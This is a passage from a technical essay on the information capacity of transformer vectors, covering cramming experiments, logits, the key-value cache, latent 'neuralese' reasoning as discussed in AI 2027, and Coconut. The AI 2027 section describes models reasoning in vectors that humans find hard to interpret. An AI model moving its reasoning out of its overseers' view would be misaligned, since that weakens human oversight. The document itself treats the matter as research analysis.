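Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove an upper limit on what any such search could achieve. They consider a prompt of p vectors, each with d coordinates between −r and r, and call r the embedding radius. The model has a finite precision ε, meaning that it can't distinguish inputs that lie in the same small cube of side ε. (Here the tolerance ε is an error in the input.) The number of different texts that the model can produce is then at most

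(1 + 2r/ε)^(dp).

The proof uses the volume argument for the packing number, with cubes instead of balls. The p vectors together form one point in a space of dp dimensions. With greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token, each point leads to exactly one text. Meyer and colleagues call a text accessible if every point in some cube of side ε leads to it, so that a small error in the input can't change the output.

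No point leads to two texts, so cubes for different texts can't overlap. The cubes all fit inside a large cube of side 2r + ε, and dividing its volume by that of a small cube gives the bound.

A vocabulary of |V| tokens allows |V|ⁿ texts of n tokens. They can all be accessible only if |V|ⁿ is no larger than the bound, and taking logarithms gives

n ≤ Cp, where C = d log₂(1 + 2r/ε) / log₂|V|.

Every text of a given length can therefore be accessible only if that length, in tokens, is at most C times the number of prompt vectors, where C is the number of bits one vector can convey divided by the number of bits needed to specify an arbitrary token.

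Beyond Cp, each additional token multiplies the number of possible texts by |V|, but the bound on accessible texts stays the same. At length Cp + j, at most one text in |V|ʲ is accessible. Pythia-1B has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so at most one text in 50,304 is accessible at one token beyond Cp, and about one in 2.5 billion at two. Some texts much longer than Cp may still be accessible, especially those the model predicts well.

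### How close the bound is to measurements

Meyer and colleagues tested these predictions by cramming texts into one to five vectors. They required the model to generate the whole text from the vectors without error, a stricter criterion than Kuratov and colleagues used. They tried 20 texts for each combination of length and number of vectors, then estimated the length at which half the attempts succeeded.

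Success rates stayed high up to a certain text length and then fell steeply. This length grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, with a slope of 137 tokens per added vector for Pythia-1B, according to slides by Meyer and colleagues. Kuratov and colleagues had also found nearly linear growth. With Llama-3.2-1B, 16 vectors could store 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector, somewhat below the 512 that a single vector could store.

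The abstract of *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* describes the bound as tight up to a factor of less than 10. The paper's results support this for only some of the models. The table shows the ratio of the theoretical slope to the slope measured on books.

| Model | Basic bound | Tightest version |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 9.24 | 6.66 |
| Pythia-410M | 9.79 | 5.99 |
| Pythia-1B | 7.77 | 4.56 |
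| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 14.1 | 7.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 20.4 | 10.82 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.3 | 10.71 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 11.52 | 8.79 |

The basic bound is within a factor of 10 only for the three Pythia models. The tightest version replaces the large cube with a box fitted to the observed range of each coordinate, and allows for some tokens being much easier to produce than others. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for example, a single token is the most probable in 81% of the box. This version assumes that successive tokens behave independently and gives the length at which about half of all texts become inaccessible, so it is an estimate, not a proven limit. With this version, two of the seven ratios still exceed 10.

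The published constants don't reproduce the ratio of 7.77 for Pythia-1B. Meyer and colleagues list d = 2,048, r = 65.68 and ε = 2⁻¹⁰, which is the spacing of 16-bit floating-point numbers just above 1. These values give a slope of 2,234 tokens per vector, about 16 times the measured 137. The slides don't specify the type of text that gave 137. If it was random tokens, a slope of about 290 on books would explain the difference. The constants also allow 34,893 bits per vector, more than the raw capacity of 32,768, so counting the possible bit patterns would give a slightly tighter bound.

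The bound doesn't fully explain the experiments either. The achieved length need not grow linearly just because its upper limit does. The bound also implies a steep fall only beyond Cp, but the measured fall comes at lengths several times shorter. Something else must set the practical limit, such as how the model processes the vectors or the search failing to find a suitable vector.

Meyer and colleagues extend the argument to prompts of any length, under a further assumption about how finely a model can distinguish whole prompts. They connect this result with a copying experiment, in which models trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens failed abruptly on longer ones. But for Pythia-1B, the theorem's limit on length has more than 11,000 digits, so the theorem can't explain failures on strings that fit in a context window. Those failures may only show that the models didn't learn to copy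 beyond their training lengths.

### Failures at the first token

The 99% threshold matters much more for generation than for counting bits. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that the remaining errors fell almost entirely on the first two tokens. Under teacher forcing, the model recovers because it receives the correct tokens afterwards, but when it generates freely, it continues from its own mistake and produces a different text.

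The gap between accuracy under teacher forcing and in free generation varies within the paper. In three comparisons using Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was at least 99% under teacher forcing, but free generation got 0.4%, 1.3% and 40% of tokens right. The last figure has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, which suggests that the model reproduced some texts almost completely and others hardly at all. These failures don't show that the vectors lack capacity. If the errors under teacher forcing are confined to the first two tokens, supplying those tokens separately would take at most 34 bits.

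Progressive cramming avoids the problem by extending the text gradually. It finds a vector that produces the first token, starts from that vector to search for one that produces the first two, and so on. It stops when 1,000 steps aren't enough to add a new token or when the text has used 10,000 steps in total. At every stage, the model's top prediction must be correct at every position, given the correct preceding tokens. This guarantees that the model reproduces the text exactly when it generates by always taking its top prediction, because each correct token becomes part of the correct context for the next.

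On 50 passages from PG-19, progressive cramming stored an average of 1,438 tokens in one Llama-3.1-8B vector, with a standard deviation of 380. The average gain was 4,391 bits, or 1.07 bits per dimension. The stricter criterion lowers the estimate by only about a tenth.

### How the search affects the result

The search method affects the result considerably. Tarasov and colleagues wrote the vector as Wz + b, where z has 256 numbers, and optimised W, z and b together for each text. The vector could still take any value at its full width, so this changed only the path of the search. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the average length of text stored rose from 335 tokens to 957, which shows that poor optimisation caused many of the earlier failures.

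For Llama-3.1-8B, an added penalty kept activations in the first four layers close to those the text would normally produce. This raised the average to 1,795 tokens and 5,605 bits, or 1.37 bits per dimension.

Pythia's low scores may have a similar cause. Kuratov and colleagues suggested that Pythia might be undertrained, but they searched with a learning rate of 0.01 for every model. In a small comparison by Tarasov and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B stored 188 tokens at that rate and 544 at 0.5. Comparisons between model families are unreliable unless the search works equally well for each.

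Information gain can also understate how much a vector stores. A model reproduces a text exactly if the correct token is the most probable one at each step, but the gain is small if the model isn't confident in its choice. Tarasov and colleagues divided the model's scores by 0.1 when computing the loss, so that small differences between scores were enough for a low loss. The average number of tokens that Llama-3.1-8B stored exactly rose from 1,424 under the ordinary loss to 1,557, but the gain fell from 4,644 bits to 2,141. The vectors still identified their texts completely, so the lower gain does not mean they held less information.

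### Steering or usable content

A vector that makes a model recite a passage might not help it answer questions about the passage. Tarasov and colleagues tested crammed vectors on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations, and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They crammed each item's opening text into a vector and placed the vector before that text, so the model's input contained both.

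With vectors from progressive cramming, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag and from 63.5% to 43.3% on ARC-Easy. Random guessing would give 25%. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test for which the model had to write its answers, cramming the prompt reduced accuracy to near zero. A random vector lowered accuracy only slightly, so an unfamiliar vector alone doesn't explain the drop.

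To find where the damage arises, Tarasov and colleagues stopped later positions from attending to the vector in selected layers. Blocking this attention in the first several layers of Llama-3.1-8B restored accuracy on HellaSwag, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. Blocking it in most of the later layers changed little, even though some of those layers had high attention to the vector. The early interactions that the model needs to reproduce the text therefore also interfere with other tasks.

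Tarasov and colleagues conclude that cramming steers the model and does not provide content that the model can use flexibly. The damage to other tasks is good evidence of steering. The HellaSwag and ARC-Easy tests are weaker evidence about content, because the original text was still present and the model did not have to get it from the vector. The vector was optimised only to make the model recite the passage, so interference with a different task is unsurprising. The model can also recover the content in two steps, by writing out the passage and then answering questions about it. The experiments do rule out using the vector as a direct replacement for the passage.

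The vectors also don't encode a passage the way a summary of its meaning would. Converting a passage to lower case hardly changes its meaning, but progressive cramming produced clearly different vectors for the two versions. Kuratov and colleagues crammed the same 64-token passages from several random starting points, and the vectors for one passage were often no more similar than those for different passages. Every straight line they checked between two vectors for the same passage contained points from which the model failed to reproduce it.

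### Depth, width and one-step generation

How much text a model can extract from a vector depends on the layers that process the vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, trained them briefly to repair the damage, and repeated progressive cramming. The table gives the average number of tokens stored.

| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | Full model |
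|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| Qwen3-8B | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 184 | 400 | – | 1,438 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers at every depth, but the usable information rises with depth. Tarasov and colleagues suggest that a wider vector can hold more text and that additional layers help extract it. The two Qwen models fit this account, since both have 36 layers and the larger one stores more at every depth.

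The paper says the amount of text stored increases monotonically with depth and model size, but SmolLM2-1.7B is an exception. It stored more with eight layers than with all 24, possibly because only the shortened versions had the extra training. With two or four layers, it also stored more than either Qwen model, despite being smaller.

The limit rises further when each layer gets its own vector. Tarasov and colleagues optimised one for each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, and the model could reproduce about 4,096 tokens, roughly ten times as many as with progressive cramming. The later layers can evidently use much more information than they get from one input vector.

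In all these experiments, the model also has the text generated so far, so the vector only has to supply what the model couldn't predict from it. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) took away that text in *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* by having the model produce all the tokens at once. According to Tarasov and colleagues, the paper found that frozen models could produce hundreds of correct tokens this way from two learned vectors, called proto-tokens.

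Mezentsev and Oseledets also found that suitable vectors form connected local regions. This is compatible with the failures that Kuratov and colleagues saw on straight lines, because a curved path between two points can stay inside a connected region even when the straight line between them leaves it.

### Optimised vectors and ordinary activations

Cramming shows that the layers of Llama-3.1-8B can use thousands of bits from a single input vector. One position in this model can therefore convey more than a few tokens. The results set no upper limit, since a better search may find vectors for longer texts.

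A model doesn't necessarily produce such vectors. Gradient descent can adjust all 4,096 numbers freely, over thousands of steps for a single text. In a forward pass, the model has to compute its activations from the prompt, and it isn't trained to pack the prompt into one vector. The five-token prompt still limits the vector at "cabinet" to 85 bits, even though a vector optimized this way could hold more in the same position.

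Models trained to compress text are better evidence than direct search of how much text a network can itself store in a vector. Kuratov and colleagues report that these models typically manage no more than about ten tokens per vector without loss, less than a hundredth of the 1,568 found by direct search. They are still imperfect evidence about ordinary language models, which aren't trained to compress text.

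A crammed vector also enters at the first layer, so the whole model can unpack it. An activation halfway through Llama-3.1-8B has only 16 layers left, and its 4,096 numbers must also hold whatever the model needs to predict the next token. The experiments with shortened models suggest that fewer layers could extract less, though they didn't test vectors inserted in the middle of a model.

Cramming also doesn't measure how much noise the stored information can survive. In the Gaussian formula, 1.19 bits per dimension corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 4. But cramming optimises each vector without adding noise, and Tarasov and colleagues found that the region of nearly perfect reproduction around a solution shrinks as the text gets longer. A crammed vector may therefore depend on much finer differences than 1.19 bits per dimension would require.

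## How much information leaves a forward pass

Llama-3.1-8B can use thousands of bits from a single optimised vector, but when it generates text, each forward pass outputs one token, which carries at most 17 bits. At each position, the model also produces a final vector, a full next-token distribution, and the keys and values that go into the cache.

| Output at one position | Numbers | Most bits it can hold | What reads it |
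|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | 1 | 17 | First layer of the next forward pass |
| Next-token distribution | 128,256 | 65,536 | Sampling software |
| Final vector | 4,096 | 65,536 | Unembedding matrix |
| Keys and values | 65,536 | 1,048,576 | Same layer at later positions |

The distribution can't hold more bits than the final vector, because the model computes it from that vector. The software normally discards the vector and the distribution once it has picked a token, so only the token and the cache can affect later text. The number 65,536 appears in both columns by coincidence, as a count of bits in one and of stored numbers in the other.

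A token carries 17 bits only if all 128,256 tokens are equally likely. In the earlier example, where "are" had a probability of 1/2 after "The keys to the cabinet", a draw from the distribution carries 1.75 bits on average. The preceding text already fixes the probabilities, so given that text, these bits come from the random draw and not from the vector. If the software always picks the most probable token, the token adds no information to the text before it.

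### The softmax bottleneck

The unembedding matrix W has 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns. It turns the final vector h, after rescaling, into the scores, or logits:

ℓ = Wh.

Whatever the value of h, the logits lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions within a 128,256-dimensional space. The model therefore can't produce most of the possible distributions over its vocabulary, a limit called the softmax bottleneck.

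In a model with one-dimensional vectors and a three-token vocabulary, if the rows of W are 1, 0 and −1, the logits are h, 0 and −h. The middle token then has a probability of 1/(1 + eʰ + e⁻ʰ), which is never more than 1/3, so no text can make that token more likely than both of the others.

With 4,096 dimensions, the limit is much less severe. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) credit Yang and colleagues (2017) with identifying the bottleneck, and cite a result by Basri and Jacobs (2026) that it doesn't restrict the logits of the k most probable tokens for reasonable values of k. Counting dimensions makes this plausible. If the rows of W for 40 tokens are linearly independent, we can choose any 40 logits for those tokens and some vector will produce them. Keeping the logits of the other 128,216 tokens below those 40 is harder.

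The bottleneck limits which distributions the model can express, but the distribution can still preserve almost everything in the final vector. If the columns of W are linearly independent, which is likely for such a tall matrix, the logits determine the rescaled vector exactly. Softmax loses at most one more number, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. All 128,256 probabilities, at full precision, would therefore determine the rescaled vector except for at most one number.

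### What a few logits reveal

Fedzechkina and colleagues tested how much information survives in a small number of logits. They showed computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects to three models that accept images, including Llama-3.2-11B. The question was always whether the scene contained a particular object, such as a blue cylinder, which takes at most one bit to answer, and the model had to reply in one word.

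The next test used linear probes to predict other facts about the scene. Some probes used the hidden state at whichever layer worked best, and others used only the logits of a fixed list of tokens, those whose logits reached the highest values in the training data. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-11B. The first three columns are about the object in the question, and the last is the average error in counting the other objects.

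| Input to the probe | Colour | Shape | Material | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 2 logits ("yes" and "no") | 14% | 37% | 51% | 1.78 |
| About 40 logits | 60% | 90% | 60% | 1.40 |
| About 80 logits | 75% | 98% | 65% | 1.18 |
| About 600 logits | 78% | 100% | 76% | 0.88 |
| Hidden state | 78% | 100% | 78% | 0.73 |

The logits for "yes" and "no" reveal almost nothing about colour, but about 80 logits reveal nearly as much as the whole hidden state. If the eight colours are equally common, 75% accuracy means these logits carry at least about 1.5 of the three bits needed to specify a colour. The probes also worked, though less well, for properties that the question didn't mention.

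The paper's results do not fully support its claim that the top two logits predict with high accuracy how much noise the researchers added to an image. For Llama-3.2-11B, the mean squared error was 0.77 with two logits, compared with 1.00 for the baseline and 0.07 with about 80 logits.

These findings matter for privacy because many commercial interfaces show users the 20 highest logits. When Fedzechkina and colleagues gave the colour probe for Llama-3.2-11B only those 20, it was still right up to 36% of the time, three times the baseline. A user can therefore learn things about the image that the one-word answer leaves out. The next forward pass doesn't get this information from the logits, because the software passes on only the token.

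### What later positions read from the cache

Later forward passes get most of their information about earlier positions from the key-value cache. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes up about a million bits per position, so a full context of about 128,000 tokens needs 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's weights.

The cache can hold far less information than its storage size. The keys and values at "cabinet" depend only on five tokens, so their million bits of storage hold at most 85 bits of information. Later positions also don't have access to everything in the residual stream at "cabinet". In each layer, a linear map produces the 2,048 cached numbers from a 4,096-dimensional vector, so at least half of the vector's dimensions have no effect on that layer's cache. The keys, which are half of the cache, influence later positions only through the attention scores.

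The blog post *information flow in transformers*, by nostalgebraist, describes the cache as a series of memory blocks, one per layer. At every position, the model writes to a block, reads that block's entries for all positions so far, and moves on to the next block. Layer 5 can therefore read what layer 5 wrote at earlier positions, but not what layer 25 wrote there, even if the software has already computed it.

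Transformers have this restriction because it makes training faster. Since no layer needs the output of a later layer at an earlier position, the software can process all tokens of a training text in parallel, one layer at a time. If layer 5 needed the output of layer 25 from the previous position, the software would have to finish one token before starting the next.

Deleting the cache would lose no information, because the software could recompute the keys and values from the tokens. Later positions still use earlier activations, since attention reads them whether the software stored or recomputed them.

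### The bandwidth argument in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, imagines a company whose models stop reasoning in text in March 2027. They feed residual-stream vectors back into their own early layers instead. The scenario calls this "neuralese" because people would probably find the vectors hard to interpret. Its argument for the change has three premises:

1. Later forward passes can read earlier activations, but only tokens carry information from later layers back to earlier ones.
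2. With a vocabulary of about 100,000, a token contains log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits, about as much as a single 16-bit number.
3. The residual stream contains thousands of such numbers.

Feeding back the residual stream could therefore transmit over 1,000 times more information than feeding back a token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio is about 3,860, since the vector has 65,536 bits and a token has at most 17.

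That ratio counts digits, most of which may not be usable. Cramming stored 4,866 bits in one vector, which lowers the ratio to about 290. Trained compression networks manage about ten tokens per vector, which lowers it to about ten. But 16.6 bits is also the maximum for a token. A token in predictable text carries only a few bits, so replacing it with a vector could increase the information by a larger factor.

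None of these ratios measures new information, because the vector is a function of the tokens before it, which are already available to the next forward pass. With unlimited computation, that pass could recompute everything in the vector. Feeding the vector back helps because it gives the early layers results that they are not deep enough to compute. The relevant quantity is therefore usable information, defined relative to what those layers can compute.

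The premise about early layers is correct, and the case for neuralese depends mainly on it. Suppose a model with 32 blocks multiplies 17 by 24 as part of a longer problem, and the result first appears in block 20. Later positions can read it from block 21 onwards, which leaves them 12 blocks to use it. Anything they compute from it appears later still, so any chain of further steps has to end by block 32. If the model writes "408" instead, the next forward pass has the result from the start and can use all 32 blocks to work with it.

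*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 post from the research group Aether, measures this limit in serial operations, which have to happen one after another. It counts five per layer, or 470 for Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers. By the same count, Llama-3.1-8B can perform 160 serial operations before it has to output a token. Attention lets positions share results, but it doesn't raise this limit, however long the text is. Writing a 1,000-token chain of thought raises Llama-3.1-8B's limit to 160,000.

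The token limit matters more when the model has to pass back more information. A three-digit number takes less than 10 bits and fits easily into one token. In the earlier example with a million features, specifying which 200 are active took up to 2,740 bits, which would need more than 160 tokens even if every token carried its full 17 bits. Latent reasoning should therefore help most when an intermediate result is large and hard to put into words.

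*AI 2027* also explains why companies might avoid neuralese. As far as its authors knew, no leading company had used it in its best models, and they suspected that the gain was too small to justify slower training. An ordinary model can learn to predict every word of "This is an example" at once. A neuralese model has to work through the positions in order, because each one needs a vector produced at the one before. The scenario predicts that this slowdown will matter less as companies spend more on the later stages of training. *13 Arguments* makes the same point and adds that no neuralese model yet worked at scale, despite considerable effort.

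### Coconut and the case for latent reasoning

The best-known attempt is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024. After reading a question, the model uses its final hidden state as the input embedding for the next position, in place of a token's embedding. It repeats this several times before writing an answer.

Coconut's training starts with written reasoning because there are no correct latent vectors for the model to imitate. The next stage replaces the first written step with latent vectors, and the model learns to predict the remaining steps and the answer. Later stages replace more steps until no written reasoning remains.

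*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) analyses the possible gains from using such vectors. It represents a problem as a graph of operations, some of which need the results of others. Adding 64 numbers in pairs, for example, takes 63 additions but only six rounds, because the additions within a round don't depend on each other.

Xu and Sato prove that a written chain can solve such a problem in a number of steps proportional to the number of operations. At each step, the model looks up the results it needs among the earlier tokens and writes one more. Latent reasoning needs a number of steps proportional only to the number of rounds, because a vector can hold the results of many operations at once. However, the proof allows the model's width to grow with the problem, so it doesn't show that a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold all the results of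 a large problem.

They also prove that, when the number of steps grows only as a power of log n for inputs of length n, latent reasoning can solve problems that written reasoning can't. The proof relies on a standard but unproven assumption about parallel computation.

The experiments used looped transformers, which feed back the vectors at every position and were easier to train than Coconut. On a task that combines 64 elements, a looped transformer was right less than 1% of the time after four iterations and always right after six, as expected from the number of rounds. Written chains failed with 16 steps and succeeded with 32. On arithmetic expressions, the looped transformer reached 99.4% accuracy after four iterations, compared with 82.5% for written chains after 64 steps. On edit distance (the cost of turning one string into another), written chains did better, reaching 94.8% after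 64 steps, compared with 90.7% for the looped transformer after eight iterations.

These comparisons favour latent reasoning somewhat, because one iteration recomputes the whole sequence while a written step computes a single position. Xu and Sato argue that an iteration and a written step take similar time on parallel hardware. The looped models also pass back far more than one vector per step, so their results don't show what Coconut can do.

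Written chains have an advantage in tasks that need randomness. For example, one can estimate how many solutions a problem has by trying random candidates and counting the successes. Sampling tokens provides that randomness, while the latent steps Xu and Sato consider are deterministic. They show that written chains can therefore approximate some counts that latent reasoning can't, again under an unproven assumption. The proof doesn't cover latent models that receive random numbers at each step.

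### Results on language tasks

Coconut's results on language tasks are mixed. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) quotes the following accuracies from Hao and colleagues. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA test logical inference, and ProsQA requires more searching among possible lines of reasoning.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
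|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning steps | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Written chain | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without staged training | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

On ProsQA, Coconut was much more accurate than written reasoning and generated 14 tokens, counting latent steps, instead of 49. The usual explanation is that a vector can represent several possible paths, whereas a token commits the model to one. On GSM8K, Coconut also generated fewer tokens but was clearly less accurate.

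A shortage of capacity is unlikely to explain why Coconut did worse than written chains of thought on GSM8K. The models were versions of GPT-2, whose vocabulary allows at most 15.6 bits per token. The written chains had about 23 tokens before the answer, so they could carry no more than about 360 bits. Coconut used six vectors of 768 numbers. If each could hold the 396 bits that cramming achieved with Pythia-160M, a model of the same width, the six could hold nearly 2,400 bits.

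Training seems to be a large part of the problem. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on an enlarged version of GSM8K. Accuracy was 43.1% with a written chain of thought and 18.7% with no reasoning. Latent models trained only on the final answer never exceeded 18.7%, because the later latent steps received very little training signal. Replacing the written steps with latent ones in stages raised accuracy to 31.2%.

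The best latent model, which used two vectors per step, reached 39.1%. During training, an extra network had to reconstruct each written step from its vectors. Chen and colleagues also tried giving every token of the written chain its own vector. Accuracy came close to that of written reasoning but didn't exceed it, even though each vector could hold far more information than a token. This may be because the vectors had been trained to imitate the written steps.

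### Loss of information and error correction

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of each written step a separate decoder could recover from the corresponding latent vectors. Recovery worsened from the first step to the sixth in every latent model they compared, and models whose vectors preserved less of the reasoning were less accurate. The link to accuracy is a correlation, and the decoder may have missed information that the model could use.

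*Why Limit the Residual Stream to Layers and Not Tokens?* attributes similar losses to overwriting, in which each latent pass replaces hidden states that contain facts the model still needs. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, GPT-2 answered 10.4% correctly with Coconut and 11.0% with written chains. Coconut gained nothing here, but such a small difference is weak evidence that it lost facts. The paper's stronger evidence is that accuracy on GSM8K fell as latent steps replaced more of the written ones, and that adding a separate memory for intermediate facts improved the results.

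Written reasoning also has a form of error correction. Picking a token rounds a continuous state to one of finitely many options, so a small error in the logits has no effect if the same token still has the highest logit. Zou and colleagues express the gap between the top logit and the others in terms of the top token's probability. If that probability is 0.99, the gap is at least 4.6. At 0.6, the guaranteed gap is only 0.4, so a much smaller error could change the token. The correction is reliable only when the model is confident, and a wrong token stays in the text that all later steps build on.

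Latent reasoning has no such rounding. Suppose that every latent step adds independent noise of variance σ² to each of d coordinates, and multiplies the length of any existing error by L. After M steps, the expected squared error is

dσ² (1 − L²ᴹ)/(1 − L²).

If L is 0.9, the squared error after six steps is 3.8 times that of a single step, and it never exceeds 5.3 times. If L is 1.1, it is 10 times as large after six steps and about 900 million times as large after 100. Errors build up even when L is below 1, as Zou and colleagues conclude, but in that case they level off. Whether long latent chains are feasible depends on which case applies to the trained model. The formula is a simplification, since a real network amplifies errors much more in some directions than in others.

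To test the idea, Zou and colleagues added Gaussian noise to a GPT-2 model that wrote out its reasoning and to one trained with Coconut. Accuracy with written reasoning stayed level until the noise passed a threshold and then dropped sharply, while accuracy with latent reasoning fell from the start. Coconut was more robust on ProsQA than on GSM8K, probably because small errors matter less in choosing between paths than in arithmetic. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the noise entered the written-reasoning model just before the output, where it has no effect unless it changes the token.

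In an ordinary transformer, noise from earlier layers would also enter the keys and values, and choosing a token wouldn't remove it from the cache. But the noise could move only to later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an error that arises in block 20 can affect later positions from block 21 to block 32, and it can reach block 1 only by changing a token. Because early layers can't read the results of late ones, small errors can't build up over thousands of steps.

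## Dense and sparse storage of task-relevant information

A residual-stream vector that carries 2,000 bits could spread them over all 4,096 coordinates or concentrate them in a hundred active features. The arrangement matters for reading the information with probes and for knowing how much of it an interpretability tool has missed. People use "dense" and "sparse" for at least four different properties, so the terms don't describe the arrangement precisely.

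### Four meanings of "sparse"

A claim that a representation is sparse can mean any of the following:

1. Few neurons or coordinates are active on any one input.
2. Few features from a larger dictionary are active on any one input.
3. A reader can determine a given fact from a few coordinates.
4. The vectors for all inputs lie close to a space of few dimensions.

A representation can have any of these properties without the others. Suppose a model has 4,096 features along perpendicular directions, and exactly one of them is active at a time, with strength 1. If the directions are the coordinate axes, the vector is one-hot, with a single 1 and 4,095 zeros. Multiplying it by a Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64, makes every coordinate 1/64 or −1/64, so the code becomes dense in coordinates. It is still sparse in features, because only one is active, and a linear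 readout along the rotated directions gives 1 for that feature and 0 for all the others.

A probe can read one fact from the rotated vector using only twelve of its 4,096 coordinates. Twelve signs can form 2¹², or 4,096, patterns, and in the standard Hadamard matrix a certain set of twelve coordinates has a different pattern for each feature. The probe adds up these twelve coordinates, with weights of 1 or −1 that match the pattern of the feature it tests for. The sum is 12/64 if that feature is active and at most 10/64 if it isn't.

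The table compares these two codes with two others, in which every feature is always active with a strength of 1 or −1 and the directions are a random rotation of the axes.

| Code | Nonzero coordinates | Active features | Coordinates needed to read one feature | Dimensions spanned | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1 | 1 of 4,096 | 1 | 4,096 | 12 |
| Rotated one-hot | 4,096 | 1 of 4,096 | 12 | 4,096 | 12 |
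| 10 features, always active | 4,096 | 10 of 10 | at most 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4,096 features, always active | 4,096 | 4,096 of 4,096 | nearly all | 4,096 | 4,096 |

The number of dimensions a code spans is a poor guide to how many bits it carries. Both one-hot codes span the whole space but carry only 12 bits per vector, because each vector identifies one of 4,096 features.

### The number of bits in a sparse code

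If exactly k of m features are active, identifying which of the C(m, k) possible sets is active takes at most log₂ C(m, k) bits. For a million features with 100 active, that is 1,468 bits. Recording the strength of each active feature to 4 bits adds 400, for a total of 1,868 bits, or 0.46 bits for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions. A dense code would hold 4,096 bits at 1 bit per dimension and 8,192 at 2 bits.

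Specifying which k of m features are active takes log₂ C(m, k) bits, which is roughly k log₂(em/k) when k is much smaller than m. Doubling the number of features therefore adds about one bit per active feature, while doubling the number of active features nearly doubles the total.

| Features (m) | Active (k) | Bits for the active set | Total with 4-bit strengths | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
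| 1,000,000 | 10 | 178 | 218 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 782 | 982 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,468 | 1,868 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 2,741 | 3,541 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 6,198 | 8,198 | 2.00 |
| 16,384 | 100 | 875 | 1,275 | 0.31 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 1,175 | 1,575 | 0.38 |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 1,801 | 2,201 | 0.54 |

A sparse code with 500 active features can carry as much information as a dense code with 2 bits per coordinate, if a reader can still tell the features apart. About 280 active features would match the 4,866 bits that cramming stored in one vector.

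These totals assume that every active set is equally likely. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, use a related count for features that switch on independently. If S is the probability that a feature is absent and H is the number of bits in its value, then m features carry

m [(1 − S)H − S log₂ S − (1 − S) log₂(1 − S)] bits.

With a million features, S = 0.9999 and H = 4, the formula gives 1,873 bits, almost the same as for exactly 100 active features. Marshall and Kirchner simplify the formula to m(1 − S)H when H is 16 or 32 bits. This leaves out the information about which features are active, which is nearly half of the total for features this rare when H is 16.

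### Facts that a few neurons reveal

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, tested how few neurons (hidden units of an MLP) a probe needs to detect a property of the text. They used k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons. Trying every subset of neurons quickly becomes impractical, so they mostly chose neurons with fast approximate methods. When k was small, they also used an algorithm that provably finds the best subset.

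"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" probed seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for over 100 yes-or-no properties, including verb tense, programming language, particular compound words and a person's occupation. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to represent some broad properties, such as whether the text is Python code. Early layers tended to use combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. For example, no single neuron was specific to the phrase "social security", but several neurons together identified it. Larger models used fewer neurons per property on average, though some properties didn't follow this trend.

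These are good examples of the third kind of sparsity, with two qualifications. If a dataset contrasts politicians with random words, a neuron for people in general could be mistaken for a neuron for politicians. The results also don't apply to the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which gives individual units a special role that the stream's coordinates lack.

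### Sparse autoencoders on data with known features

Sparse autoencoders address the second kind of sparsity. The entries in an autoencoder's list of feature strengths are called latents, to distinguish them from the model's own features. Nobody knows a trained model's true features, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial activations generated from features the researchers chose.

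Each artificial vector had 100 numbers and was a weighted sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 random directions. Four types of autoencoder had to find these directions. Each had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so the settings matched the data. When all features were equally common, a type called TopK, which keeps exactly the k largest strengths, found 99.9% of them. The other three found almost none, even though their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. (Explained variance is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and zero for one that always outputs the average vector.)

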